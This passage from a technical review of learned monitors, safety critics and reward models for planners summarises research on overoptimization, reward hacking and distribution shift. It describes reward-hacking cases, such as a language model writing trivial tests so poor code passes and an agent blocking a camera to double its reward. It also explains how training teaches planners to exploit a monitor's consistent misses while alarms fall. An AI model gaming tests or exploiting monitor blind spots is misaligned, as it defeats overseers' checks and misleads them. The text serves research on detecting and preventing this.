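|true gain − predicted gain| ≤ σₑ × s,

where both gains are relative to the plain average. The planner can therefore guarantee a gain of at least the predicted gain minus σₑ × s.

Suppose four proposals have scores of 10, 8, 6 and 4. The table compares three ways of weighting them, with the guaranteed gain for two sizes of error:

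| Weights | Distance moved | Predicted gain | Guaranteed gain if σₑ = 1 | Guaranteed gain if σₑ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1.33, 0.67, 0 | 0.75 | 1.67 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73 | 3.00 | 1.27 | −0.46 |

Choosing the top proposal outright is worthwhile with the smaller error, but with the larger error it could give a worse result than not searching. The graded weights still guarantee a small gain with the larger error.

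No weighting can guarantee a gain once the error spread is as large as the standard deviation of the scores, which is 2.24 in this example, because the scores could then consist entirely of error. The error spread reaches that size exactly when the scores have no positive correlation with the true returns over the proposals, provided the returns are expressed in the scorer's units. At the drawer scorer's correlation of 0.07, the error spread is 99.8% of the score spread, so weighting can guarantee almost no gain.

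Up to this limit, the best guarantee comes from weights that rise in a straight line with the score and are zero below a cutoff:

wᵢ = max(0, (score of plan i − c) / λ)

The cutoff c makes the weights average 1, and the temperature is right when λ × s equals the error spread. The planner can check this from its own weights if it has the error spread.

The bound assumes the worst possible pattern of errors, in which the scorer overrates the plans that the planner chooses. For 256 equally good proposals with an error spread of 1, the scorer could overrate the chosen one by 16, whereas independent normal errors would overrate it by about 2.8 on average. To guarantee a gain for the top proposal alone, normally distributed scores would need a correlation of about 0.98 with the true returns. The required correlation rises with the number of proposals, N, because the possible loss grows with √N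 while the top score's lead grows only with about √(2 ln N).

In a check on 2,042 states from the experiments, planners that used the true error spread never lost return by searching. On average, they gained 0.05 to 0.53 standard deviations of true plan return. Hard search gained more on average in ten of 13 settings, but it lost 1.6 to 8.0 standard deviations in its worst states. A robot that replans at every step is likely to reach such a state eventually.

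The guarantee covers only the choice among proposals at a single step. It doesn't cover the harm from adding noise to the cloned policy's plan, or consequences beyond the plan's 20 steps. On the plate, the choices still brought a gain on average, and the loss came from what happened later.

### What reduced the losses

Bakshi and Bose compared several remedies. The next table gives the true return, with the number of successful runs for the arm tasks in brackets. "No search" means the plain average of all 256 proposals. The two ensemble methods used hard search with five scorers:

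| Method | Running | Hopping | Drawer, simulated labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 233 | 418 | 852 (10/10) | 852 (10/10) | 1,051 (10/10) |
| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 (10/10) | 261 (1/10) | 406 (8/10) |
| Straight-line weights on the ensemble average | 485 | 448 | 538 (6/10) | 219 (0/10) | 360 (7/10) |
| Calibration on 100 pairs | 357 | 539 | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |

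#### Cautious ensembles

The cautious ensemble subtracts one standard deviation of the five scores from their average, so it penalizes plans whose scores differ widely. On the drawer task with simulated labels, this raised the return from 504 to 801. With human labels, the arm opened the drawer in only one of ten runs. These results fit the two patterns described above. In the simulated case, the scores differed in the unfamiliar corner of the workspace, so the penalty kept the arm away from it. The penalty didn't help with human labels because the scorers were all trained on the same ties and made the same mistakes.

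Across the experiments, the ensemble's disagreement understated the true error spread by a factor of up to 2.8. Under the earlier formula for shared errors, five scorers would produce a gap this large if their errors had a correlation of about 0.88. A planner that used this disagreement to set its temperature would search much too hard.

#### Gentler search

With human labels, the standard planner never opened the drawer at temperatures of 0.1 or below, but gentle search always did. Within each task, the true return depended mostly on how far the planner had moved from its original proposals, and much less on its weighting formula. Returns on running and hopping rose at first and then fell, while returns on the drawer and plate tasks (with 500 labels) fell from the start. A designer therefore can't choose one safe temperature for all tasks. Bakshi and Bose estimate that the drawer task needed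 about 1,200 simulated labels before even a little search helped.

#### Calibration on the planner's own proposals

The calibrated method estimates the error spread directly. Before the robot is put to use, somebody ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. If the scorer agrees with a share c of these rankings, its estimated correlation with the true returns is

ρ = sin(π(c − ½)).

Agreement on half of the pairs gives a correlation of 0, and the planner then doesn't search. Agreement on 75% gives a correlation of 0.71, and the planner sets its temperature assuming that the error spread is √(1 − 0.71²) ≈ 0.71 times the score spread.

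With only 100 pairs, the agreement rate of a scorer that is no better than guessing has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so it could easily reach 55% by chance. That rate corresponds to a correlation of 0.16. For normally distributed scores, the planner would then move a distance of only about 0.5, compared with 16 for hard search, so an error of this size does limited damage.

The calibrated planner succeeded in every run on the drawer and the plate. Bakshi and Bose call it the safest fix they tested, but on these tasks it was safe largely because it searched so little. It scored slightly lower than the plain average on the drawer with simulated labels, clearly lower on the plate, and lower than the cloned policy on both. It beat the cloned policy only in hopping, by 539 to 502.

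Most of these calibrations also ranked the pairs by their true returns, which nobody would have for a real robot. When one of the two researchers ranked the pairs for a scorer trained on his own labels, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs, because his rankings repeated the mistakes that the scorer had learned from him. The drawer opened in all 10 runs with the other researcher's rankings. Both researchers called about 70% of the pairs ties, and correcting for these ties also restored the first researcher's result to 10 of 10. It is probably safest for one person to label the training data and another to do the calibration.

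#### Labels where the planner goes

Changing the training data was the most effective remedy. Bakshi and Bose trained a drawer scorer on 250 of the original pairs, let the planner search against it, and labelled 250 new pairs from the resulting attempts. With the same total of 500 labels, hard search achieved a return of 834 instead of 504 and opened the drawer in 8 of 10 runs. Adding a cautious ensemble raised the return to 975, and the drawer opened in every run. This was better than the cloned policy's 898 and about as good as hard search with 2,000 of the original labels.

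The new labels cover the cases that the first scorer got wrong and the planner's search found. On a real robot, collecting them means letting the planner carry out bad plans, so the first rounds would have to take place in a simulator or under supervision. This test covered one task with simulated labels, and it doesn't show whether people could have judged the new pairs reliably.

This work is a preprint, and all of these results come from simulations with small networks, mostly with ten runs per setting. Only two people provided the human labels. The most general lesson, and the easiest to apply, is that a scorer should be tested on proposals from the planner that will use it.

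### When searching harder did no damage

Search against a learned scorer doesn't always fail. In the window task, the plain average had a return of 295, while hard search reached 375 to 392, regardless of the number of labels. Most of the states the robot visited were missing from the labelled data even without search, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't make a scorer exploitable. Bakshi and Bose point out that adding noise to the plan did little harm in this task, and that selection more than made up for it. In a button-pressing task, searching made no clear difference.

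Younger tested whether a more efficient search would find more of a model's errors. Most planners in learned world models sample action sequences and keep the good ones. Younger's planner starts from a sampled plan and improves it with gradients, which show how a small change in each action would affect the predicted result. It uses a method called successive convexification, which repeatedly replaces the problem near the current plan with a simpler one that has a single best solution, and solves that. Such a planner might follow the gradients straight to plans that the model wrongly scores as excellent.

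To check this, Younger compared each plan's predicted return with the discounted return the robot then received. All the planners overestimated the return, by 2.05 to 2.19 for 10-step plans and by 2.41 to 2.56 for 30-step plans. The overestimate from the gradient-based planner with a sampled start was within the sampling planners' range for 10 and 20 steps and 0.02 above it for 30, a difference that chance could easily explain.

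The experiment therefore gives no sign that gradients exploit the model more than sampling does, though both methods may still exploit it. Younger attributes the shared optimism to the way the value estimator learns, which deliberately favours the better actions in the records. But the comparison didn't include a planner that doesn't search for high predicted returns, so it can't show how much of the optimism came from the search.

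Giving the sampling planners 128 times as many sequences also had little clear effect. In the easier of two navigation tasks, the violation rate went from 23% to 24% for one planner and from 18% to 26% for the other, and in the harder task it barely changed. The optimizer's curse doesn't predict a dramatic change here, because with independent errors, going from 512 sequences to 65,536 would increase the average overestimate from 3.0 to 4.3 standard deviations.

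The network that predicts the distance to the nearest hazard remained a useful monitor, even though the planners had searched for plans that satisfied it. When a plan met the safety condition in the model, a violation followed within the plan's length about once in 2,000 steps, compared with about once in 30 when the plan failed the condition. The network had learned from around a million recorded steps, each with a measured distance, which is far more information than the few hundred comparisons between clips used to train the drawer scorers. That may be why it held up better than they did, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

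Requiring a larger distance from hazards reduced violations only up to a point. In the harder task, a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 metres reduced the share of attempts with a violation from 37% to 13%, but a margin of 0.5 metres raised it to 43%. The 0.5 metre margin ruled out so much space that the planner often found no acceptable plan nearby and carried out an unacceptable one. For each planner, between 93% and 98% of violations came after the safety network had flagged the plan, and Younger's system had no fallback for those steps.

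## What happens when a planner is trained on its monitor's score

Training a planner on its monitor's score makes proposals that score well more likely in future. If the monitor scores some proposals too highly, the planner learns to make them and continues to do so after training ends. A planner that instead searches against its monitor at run time has to find the monitor's errors again at every decision.

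Suppose the delivery robot's planner proposes a shortcut through a car park on 1% of trips, and the monitor scores it one point above other routes that are just as good. Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of a route by e (about 2.7) for every point of its lead. The planner then proposes the shortcut on 60% of trips after five rounds and on over 99% after ten. An unchanged planner that picked the highest-scoring of ten sampled routes would sample the shortcut on only about 10% of trips, however long it operated.

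Because the planner uses the same network for every street, training on one car park can also make it more likely to take shortcuts through others, including more dangerous ones.

### Blocking and training

A monitor that only blocks proposals does not change the planner. If 10% of proposals are dangerous shortcuts and the monitor catches 95% of them, 0.5% of all proposals are dangerous shortcuts that go ahead. This share stays the same as long as the planner and its environment don't change.

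Suppose engineers retrain the planner with a penalty for every alarm. The shortcuts the monitor catches disappear, but those it misses bring no penalty and save time, so they score higher than safe routes. If the missed shortcuts have a common feature that the network can learn, and they score one point higher, five rounds of training raise their share of routes from 0.5% to about 45%. Meanwhile, alarms fall almost to zero, so anyone counting them would think the planner had become safer.

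If the monitor missed 5% of shortcuts at random, the planner could not learn which ones would escape a penalty. Every shortcut would carry the same 95% chance of a penalty, and a large enough penalty would make the planner avoid them all. The errors of a monitor used in training therefore need to be few and to have no pattern that the planner can learn.

A monitor that blocks actions during training also affects what the planner learns, because a blocked action usually gets less reward than one that passes. If the monitor is a learned safety critic, the planner can learn to take unsafe actions that the critic misses. A formally derived shield has no such misses as long as its model of the environment is accurate. Engineers who train several planners and keep the one with the fewest alarms also select for misses, though much more weakly.

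### A large reward model in place of the truth

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true quality of a language model's answers changes as the model gets better at earning a learned score. The score came from a reward model, a value estimator trained on comparisons between answers. Human judgements of true quality would have cost too much, so the researchers used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimized answers for a smaller model's score and used the large model to measure their quality.

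They optimized either by best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the top-scored one, or by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. To measure how far each method departed from the starting policy π₀, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = E[ln(π(y) / π₀(y))]

The average is over answers y from the optimized policy π. If every answer π gives is ten times as likely as it was before optimization, the divergence is ln 10 ≈ 2.3. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

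With d = √KL, the gain in true quality R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the reward model and its data. Both curves rise and then fall, while the smaller model's score keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5, drops to 1.35 at d = 8 and turns negative beyond d = 12.

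Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it held up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the fall was gentler. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, but reached a higher peak in true quality. Training is therefore not always worse than selection at a given level of optimization, but it carries the particular danger that the errors stay in the policy.

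Normally distributed noise in the score can't explain the fall in true quality. With such noise, true quality would still rise, but more slowly than the score, as in the earlier example with 100 plans. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

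The experiment uses the large reward model in place of human judgement, so it leaves out errors in that judgement. Gao and colleagues also thought their language models were too weak to deliberately manipulate a reward model, and they warned that the curves may not hold for systems that can.

### How much optimization the data can support

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It fitted the reinforcement learning curve to results from these methods. When GPT-4 judged quality, the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

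Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for a simplified case in which the true quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the largest KL divergence allowed between the policy and the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound combines two limits. The KL constraint limits the policy's gain to at most σ√(2K). The M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so the policy can't do better than the best relevant answer among them.

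With p = 0.01 and 10,000 comparisons, the bound on the gain stops rising at a KL divergence of 5.3, where it is 3.3σ. A hundred times as many comparisons raise these figures to only 9.9 and 4.5σ. The bound levels off instead of falling because it describes the best possible use of the data. A learned reward model can use the data less well, and true quality can then fall.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth by treating the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true quality that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192. For the smallest model, a curve in √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a curve in ln M and 57% for a straight line in M. The data therefore strongly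 support slow growth but do little to settle its exact form. The larger sets of comparisons also covered more prompts, and this added variety may account for some of the gain.

Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy. Their result suggests how far to optimize for a given amount of data, but it doesn't show how learned errors persist or spread.

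### Inversions

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimizing a proxy could make a policy worse. Reward hacking is their name for good performance on the proxy that comes with poor true performance. For it to occur, there must be an inversion, a pair of policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′),

where J is the expected return. Skalse and colleagues call the two reward functions hackable if such a pair exists.

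In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 2, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom never causes this inversion, provided the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

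The inversions reappear once the robot can choose any probability of cleaning each room. If it cleans the attic 10 percentage points more often and the kitchen 20 points less often, its proxy return rises by 0.1 and its true return falls by 0.1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a planner can vary all its action probabilities at least slightly, a proxy without inversions must rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two gives every policy the same return. This still holds if the planner is restricted to policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy, or to policies that are nearly deterministic.

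Skalse and colleagues show that for any true reward over a finite list of policies, there is a useful proxy that ties some policies the true reward ranks differently but never reverses a ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small correction, which excludes cases such as a list of only two policies. A proxy that ties those two no longer distinguishes between any policies, so it isn't useful.

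The 2026 paper's main result concerns planners with the right reward and an inaccurate world model. The earlier proof doesn't apply to this case because expected return is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities. The new proof considers small changes to a policy. If some change raises the return in the model but lowers it in reality, there is an inversion. If no small change to any policy does this, the ranking of all policies is the same in the model as in reality. The result is the same as for rewards, except that limiting the policies to a finite list no longer guarantees that a useful model without inversions exists.

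None of these theorems implies that a planner will find a harmful inversion. The two policies may differ by a negligible amount, or both may be too poor for training to settle on either. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from guaranteeing hacking. They cite a study by Alexander Pan and others in which optimizing hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

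A less strict definition counts a proxy as hackable only if it is correlated with the true reward and its best policy earns less true reward than a trusted reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and proves, under its assumptions, that the repaired reward isn't hackable. An engineer who wants to know whether training can make an existing planner worse probably needs this weaker guarantee more than a perfect ranking.

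### The safe horizon

Small inversions matter little, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also studies when large ones are impossible. It calls a world model ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one is better by more than ε in reality and the other is better by more than ε according to the model.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point per trip until it breaks down for good. The left ramp is harmless, while the right ramp disables the robot on 1% of trips. Its world model has the two ramps the wrong way round, so the planner always takes the right one. The cost depends on how far ahead the planner looks, which the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) measures:

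| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | True return, left ramp | True return, right ramp | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.909 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 50.3 | 49.7 |

This is the worst case for a model with an error of 1%. In general, let δ be the largest error in the predicted probability of any set of next states, over all states and actions, and let each reward lie between 0 and 1. With an effective horizon of h, the model then misjudges the return of any policy by at most

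B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

An inversion larger than ε on both sides requires errors on the two policies that add up to more than 2ε, so it is impossible if B ≤ ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon:

H = ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11, as in the middle row of the table. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the effective horizon below √(ε/δ), which is 10 here. Planning ten times as far with the same tolerance requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

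Under this bound, the planner can lose up to 2ε, not just ε, because it may choose the truly worse of two policies that the model rates as equal.

The formula is also hard to apply to a real robot. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and nobody can measure the largest error over all of them. One badly mispredicted situation, even one the robot will rarely encounter, is enough to bring δ close to 1 and the safe horizon down to 1 + ε. The square-root rule is therefore less useful for testing a particular model than for showing how much more accurate models must be to plan further ahead.

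### Remedies

#### Keeping the monitor out of training

The simplest remedy is to use the monitor only for blocking, and keep its score out of training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that penalizing flagged behaviour in training can degrade the monitor, and that the monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it works later. The drawback of using the monitor only for blocking is that the planner never learns to avoid what the monitor blocks, so the robot falls back on its safe controller more often.

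Engineers could train the planner on one monitor's score and use a second monitor only to block proposals. But if the two monitors share errors, as in the earlier example of correlated misses, the second will also miss many of the harmful proposals that remain after training. Training could even make the planner more likely to produce the proposals that both monitors miss.

#### Retraining on new behaviour

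Engineers can also collect new labels for the planner's current behavior and retrain the monitor on them before training the planner further. In Bakshi and Bose's experiments, this was the remedy that worked best against run-time search.

Gao and colleagues calculated the possible benefit for reinforcement learning. If k reward models in turn each guide a distance of d/k, the final gain is

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

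With the earlier values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single reward model gives a gain of 1.35 at d = 8. Two reward models, each covering a distance of 4, give gains of 1.78 each, or 3.56 in total. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test it, and it can't hold for very large k because it would predict unlimited gains.

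#### Staying near a trusted policy

A designer can reduce the planner's score in proportion to its KL divergence from a trusted policy, so that the planner departs from that policy only for a large enough gain. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early. It allowed a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve true quality. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

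A small distance from the trusted policy also doesn't guarantee a small change in risk. Suppose the trusted policy takes a dangerous action with probability 0.001 and the new one takes it with probability 0.1, while the relative frequencies of all other actions stay the same. The KL divergence is only 0.37, less than for picking the best of three answers, even though the dangerous action is now a hundred times as likely. But if the trusted policy never takes the action, any finite limit on the divergence prevents the new policy from taking it.

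#### Approving single steps

Some reward hacks take several steps, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting its absence. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach them because it credits early actions with later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this credit. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains the agent to choose

a* = the action a with the highest r(s, a) + A(s, a),

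where r is the immediate reward and A is an overseer's approval, based on how useful the action seems for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways whose benefit the overseer foresees.

In an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. It received one reward for correct tests, even if they covered the problem poorly, and another for code that passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. With MONA and the same rewards, it received less reward during training but wrote code that did better on separate, high-quality tests. The result held across ten training runs per method. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had instructed the model to act as a bad programmer, which may have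 affected what it learned.

Farquhar and colleagues studied longer sequences in a small grid world. An agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ended the attempt when it detected a box going in. By blocking the camera with a box, the agent could push in both and collect the reward twice. An agent trained with MONA and accurate approval pushed in one box, while agents that optimized over long horizons blocked the camera. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still performed well without hacking. The approval came from a policy that already behaved as intended, which an overseer of a new task wouldn't have.

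The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In another task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the job, and multi-step reward hacking returned. The restriction also means that the agent can't learn a good strategy if the overseer fails to foresee its value. For systems of the time, Farquhar and colleagues recommended better monitoring before resorting to MONA.

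MONA also doesn't prevent one-step hacks, such as hard-coding the answers the tests expect. If a monitor supplies the approval and overrates an action, training will still teach the planner to take it.

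## How monitors perform under distribution shift

Training a planner on its monitor's score changes the planner, so the monitor soon has to judge proposals unlike any it learned from. This is one of four ways in which distribution shift can arise:

- The surroundings change, as when the delivery robot meets its first snowfall.
- The planner changes and reaches new states, such as a district that earlier versions never entered.
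- The monitor's own interventions lead somewhere new. A robot that brakes halfway down a ramp may be in a position that no recorded trip contains.
- Somebody picks the situation on purpose, like a teenager who has discovered that a traffic cone makes the robot turn round.

A monitor can work under one kind of distribution shift and fail under another. For example, adding snow to images from old trips can test how a monitor handles changed images, but not what happens after it intervenes.

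### Risk and uncertainty from one critic

Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, built a safety critic that estimates risk and uncertainty in a single pass, whereas an ensemble has to run several networks. Like the critics described earlier, it learns the discounted probability of future failure. But its network outputs four numbers for each action, m, ν, a and b, which the monitor converts as follows:

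risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

uncertainty = b / (ν(a − 1))

ν works like a count of the observations behind the estimate, while a and b describe how widely the outcomes scatter. Training penalizes the network for high values of ν or a when its risk estimate is far off.

Suppose the network outputs m = −1.5, a = 3 and b = 1, which gives a risk of 0.18. The uncertainty is 0.25 if ν is 2, but 1 if ν is 0.5. One of the tasks used thresholds of 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty. With these thresholds, the monitor would allow the action if ν is 2, but would hand control to a recovery policy trained on human demonstrations if ν is 0.5, even though the estimated risk is the same.

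The network estimates ν without counting observations, so it could also overestimate ν in an unfamiliar situation. As a check, Shithil and Liu trained the critic on 10%, 50% and 100% of 200 recordings from one difficult region. Its uncertainty on 50 other recordings fell as the training data increased, as expected if the uncertainty reflects a lack of data.

They tested the critic on three tasks. A simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack, another had to carry a nut to a peg, and a real arm had to plug a USB connector into a motherboard. To create a shift, they altered the appearance and layout of the simulated scenes, and added distracting objects and moved cables around the real one. The table gives the balanced accuracy for telling safe runs from unsafe ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

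| Task | Conditions | SQRL-style critic | Ensemble | SEVI, risk only | SEVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Familiar | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Blocks | Shifted | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Nut | Familiar | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Nut | Shifted | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| USB | Familiar | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| USB | Shifted | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

SEVI did best in every row but still lost 10 to 13 points under shift. Without the uncertainty threshold, it did about as well as the SQRL-style critic, so its advantage comes from the uncertainty estimate, not from better risk estimates.

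The averages also don't show how much more often SEVI missed unsafe runs than safe ones. Under shift, it recognized 88%, 83% and 91% of the safe runs in the three tasks, but only 73%, 48% (in the nut task) and 57% of the unsafe ones.

### Two critics on rough ground

A safety critic can score either a state or an action in a state, and the choice affects which shifts it can handle. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) compares both kinds on a simulated four-legged robot. The critics learned on flat ground to predict whether the robot would stay on its feet for a short time ahead. The researchers then tested them on uneven ground, with stronger pushes and with random noise added to the robot's actions.

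The critic scores only states, so the monitor uses a simulator to predict the state that an action will lead to. On uneven ground, the simulator no longer matched the robot's real movements. In one run, the predicted state's safety score dropped to about 0.5 while the actual next state scored close to 1, so the monitor corrected a harmless action. Ju and colleagues point out that the opposite error, where the predicted state scores higher than the actual one, would hide an impending fall.

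The state-action critic learns from what followed each action and needs no simulator at run time. The robot completed more episodes with this critic under pushes and on changed terrain. The state-only critic did better when action noise was frequent, probably because the state-action critic also takes the action as an input, and noisy actions differ from those in its training data.

The state-action critic also got worse on uneven ground. In tests with pushes, it classified 8% of unsafe episodes as safe on flat ground and 17.6% on uneven ground. Its average warning before a fall shrank from 30 steps to 25, or from 0.6 to 0.5 seconds. Ju and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 62% on flat ground and 58% on uneven ground, which is too low to be consistent with their other error rates, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

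Looking further ahead didn't solve the problem. Critics that predicted half a second ahead gave the best compromise between safety and performance. Those that predicted a full second ahead were harder to train and became too cautious under shift.

### When all the models agree and are wrong

In the terrain study, disagreement among five critics rose in unfamiliar conditions. But Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, describe a shift that an ensemble doesn't detect. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast.

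One of the tested filters, UNISafe, treats a step as a failure if the models in an ensemble disagree too much about its outcome. The disagreement stayed below the threshold from the moment the car entered the zone until it hit an obstacle. A map of the disagreement across positions and headings showed no noticeable difference between inside and outside the zone.

Suppose the car moved 10 centimetres per step in every recording but now moves 15. The networks all learned to predict 10, so their disagreement is close to zero even though the prediction error is 5 centimetres. The car's position and heading still resemble those in the recordings, and only the movement that follows has changed. The classifiers in *Available Guardrails* had the same problem when the correct outcomes changed but the inputs stayed the same.

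Another filter, ACoFi, also failed to prevent a crash. It adjusts its threshold when a learned safety estimate exceeds the estimate's training target. For several steps after the car entered the zone, the excess stayed at zero because the estimate and the target came from the same wrong world model.

#### Predictions that drift back to familiar states

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found another way that disagreement can fail to reveal an error. They studied Dreamer, a widely used type of world model that compresses camera images into latent states. Cao and Bansal's filters relied on the same type. Berger and colleagues trained Dreamer five times on each of four simulated tasks, along with an ensemble of five networks that predicted the next latent state.

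They then let the world model predict 50 steps ahead without new images, starting either from states where the ensemble agreed most or from states where it disagreed most. To measure the true error, they decoded the predicted body positions and compared them with those the simulator produced for the same actions.

The prediction errors grew whether the starting state was familiar or unfamiliar. The networks' disagreement stayed low throughout when the starting state was familiar. It began high when the state was unfamiliar, but soon fell to the same low level even though the errors kept growing. The predictions had apparently drifted towards states that were common in the training data, where the networks agree, while the simulated body was in a different state. For the delivery robot, this would be like sliding off the kerb while its world model predicts a smooth return to the pavement.

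The world model also predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator. Berger and colleagues suggest this is because the common states were also those where the robot performed well. A value estimator or safety value learned from such predictions could also be too optimistic. When the world model received a new image at every step, its reward predictions were accurate. Disagreement about the next step can therefore be useful even if disagreement about a long prediction is not.

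Berger and colleagues caution that their evidence for the drift itself is a visual comparison of trajectories, not a proof. They suspect the drift comes from how these models compress images. If so, a better uncertainty estimate alone would not fix it.

Similar problems occur outside robotics. *Position*, a paper on the limits of uncertainty estimates, shows that a systematic error in a model makes uncertainty due to chance look larger and uncertainty due to ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) look smaller. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* finds that epistemic uncertainty can collapse as networks grow. This may be because a large network already behaves like an average of many smaller ones, so several large networks make similar predictions.

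### Conformal prediction

A designer can also measure a model's errors directly. Conformal prediction turns a record of past errors into a margin that the next error will exceed only with a chosen probability. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes the standard method and a version for changing conditions.

Suppose the delivery robot predicts its braking distance, and engineers want a margin that holds 90% of the time. They record 99 stops that they didn't use for training, sort the prediction errors by size, and use the 90th smallest, say 12 centimetres, as the margin. The next error then has a 90% probability of being at most 12 centimetres.

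This works because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking of all the errors, and in 90 of them it is within the margin. In general, for n recorded cases and an allowed error rate α, the probability is

⌈n(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1),

where the brackets mean rounding up. The method makes no assumption about how good the model is. A poor model simply gets a wide margin.

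It assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. Snow breaks this assumption because errors are larger after the snowfall than before it. Successive moments of one trip are not exchangeable either, since each depends on the last, so designers often use whole trips as the cases.

Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all stops. If one stop in ten is on wet ground, the margin could hold 95% of the time on dry ground and only 45% on wet ground.

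UNISafe sets its threshold with this method, using familiar recordings as the cases. The guarantee therefore limits how often the filter treats a familiar step as unfamiliar, but not how often it misses an unfamiliar one, so a correctly calibrated threshold could still fail on the slippery road.

### A margin that adapts

Adaptive conformal inference widens the margin after large errors and narrows it after small ones. After each step t, it updates a working error rate αₜ:

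αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, λ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. The next margin is the 1 − αₜ₊₁ quantile of the past errors.

With a target of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05, each error above the margin lowers the working rate by 0.04, which widens the margin. Each error within the margin raises the rate by 0.01. The rate stays level if one error in five exceeds the margin, which matches the target. If the first five errors all exceed it, the working rate falls from 0.2 to 0 and the margin becomes infinite.

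Gibbs and Candès prove that after T steps

|observed error rate − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ) / (λT),

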